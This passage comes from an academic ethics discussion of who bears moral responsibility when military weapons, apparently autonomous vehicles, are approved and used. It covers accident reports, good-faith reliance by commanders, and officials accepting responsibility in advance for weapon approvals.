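An investigation also changes what later commanders can claim. The first commander relied on the approval in good faith. After reading the accident report, a commander who uses the same version on muddy roads can hardly claim good faith, and neither can an official who leaves the approval unchanged. If the report stays secret, another commander may rely on the approval in good faith and put another driver at the same risk.

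The moral gambit may be more useful in approving a weapon than in deciding to launch it, even to people who reject Taddeo and Blanchard's restriction to non-lethal weapons. The approving official could sign a statement of the conditions the trials covered and accept responsibility in advance for any errors in it. This would place responsibility on someone who could have asked the testers whether the vehicles were clean. Chomanski's doubts still apply, because the commitment matters only if someone is willing to enforce it. If officials face dismissal for a bad approval but no penalty for a bad refusal, they may also turn down sound weapons that would have protected their own troops.
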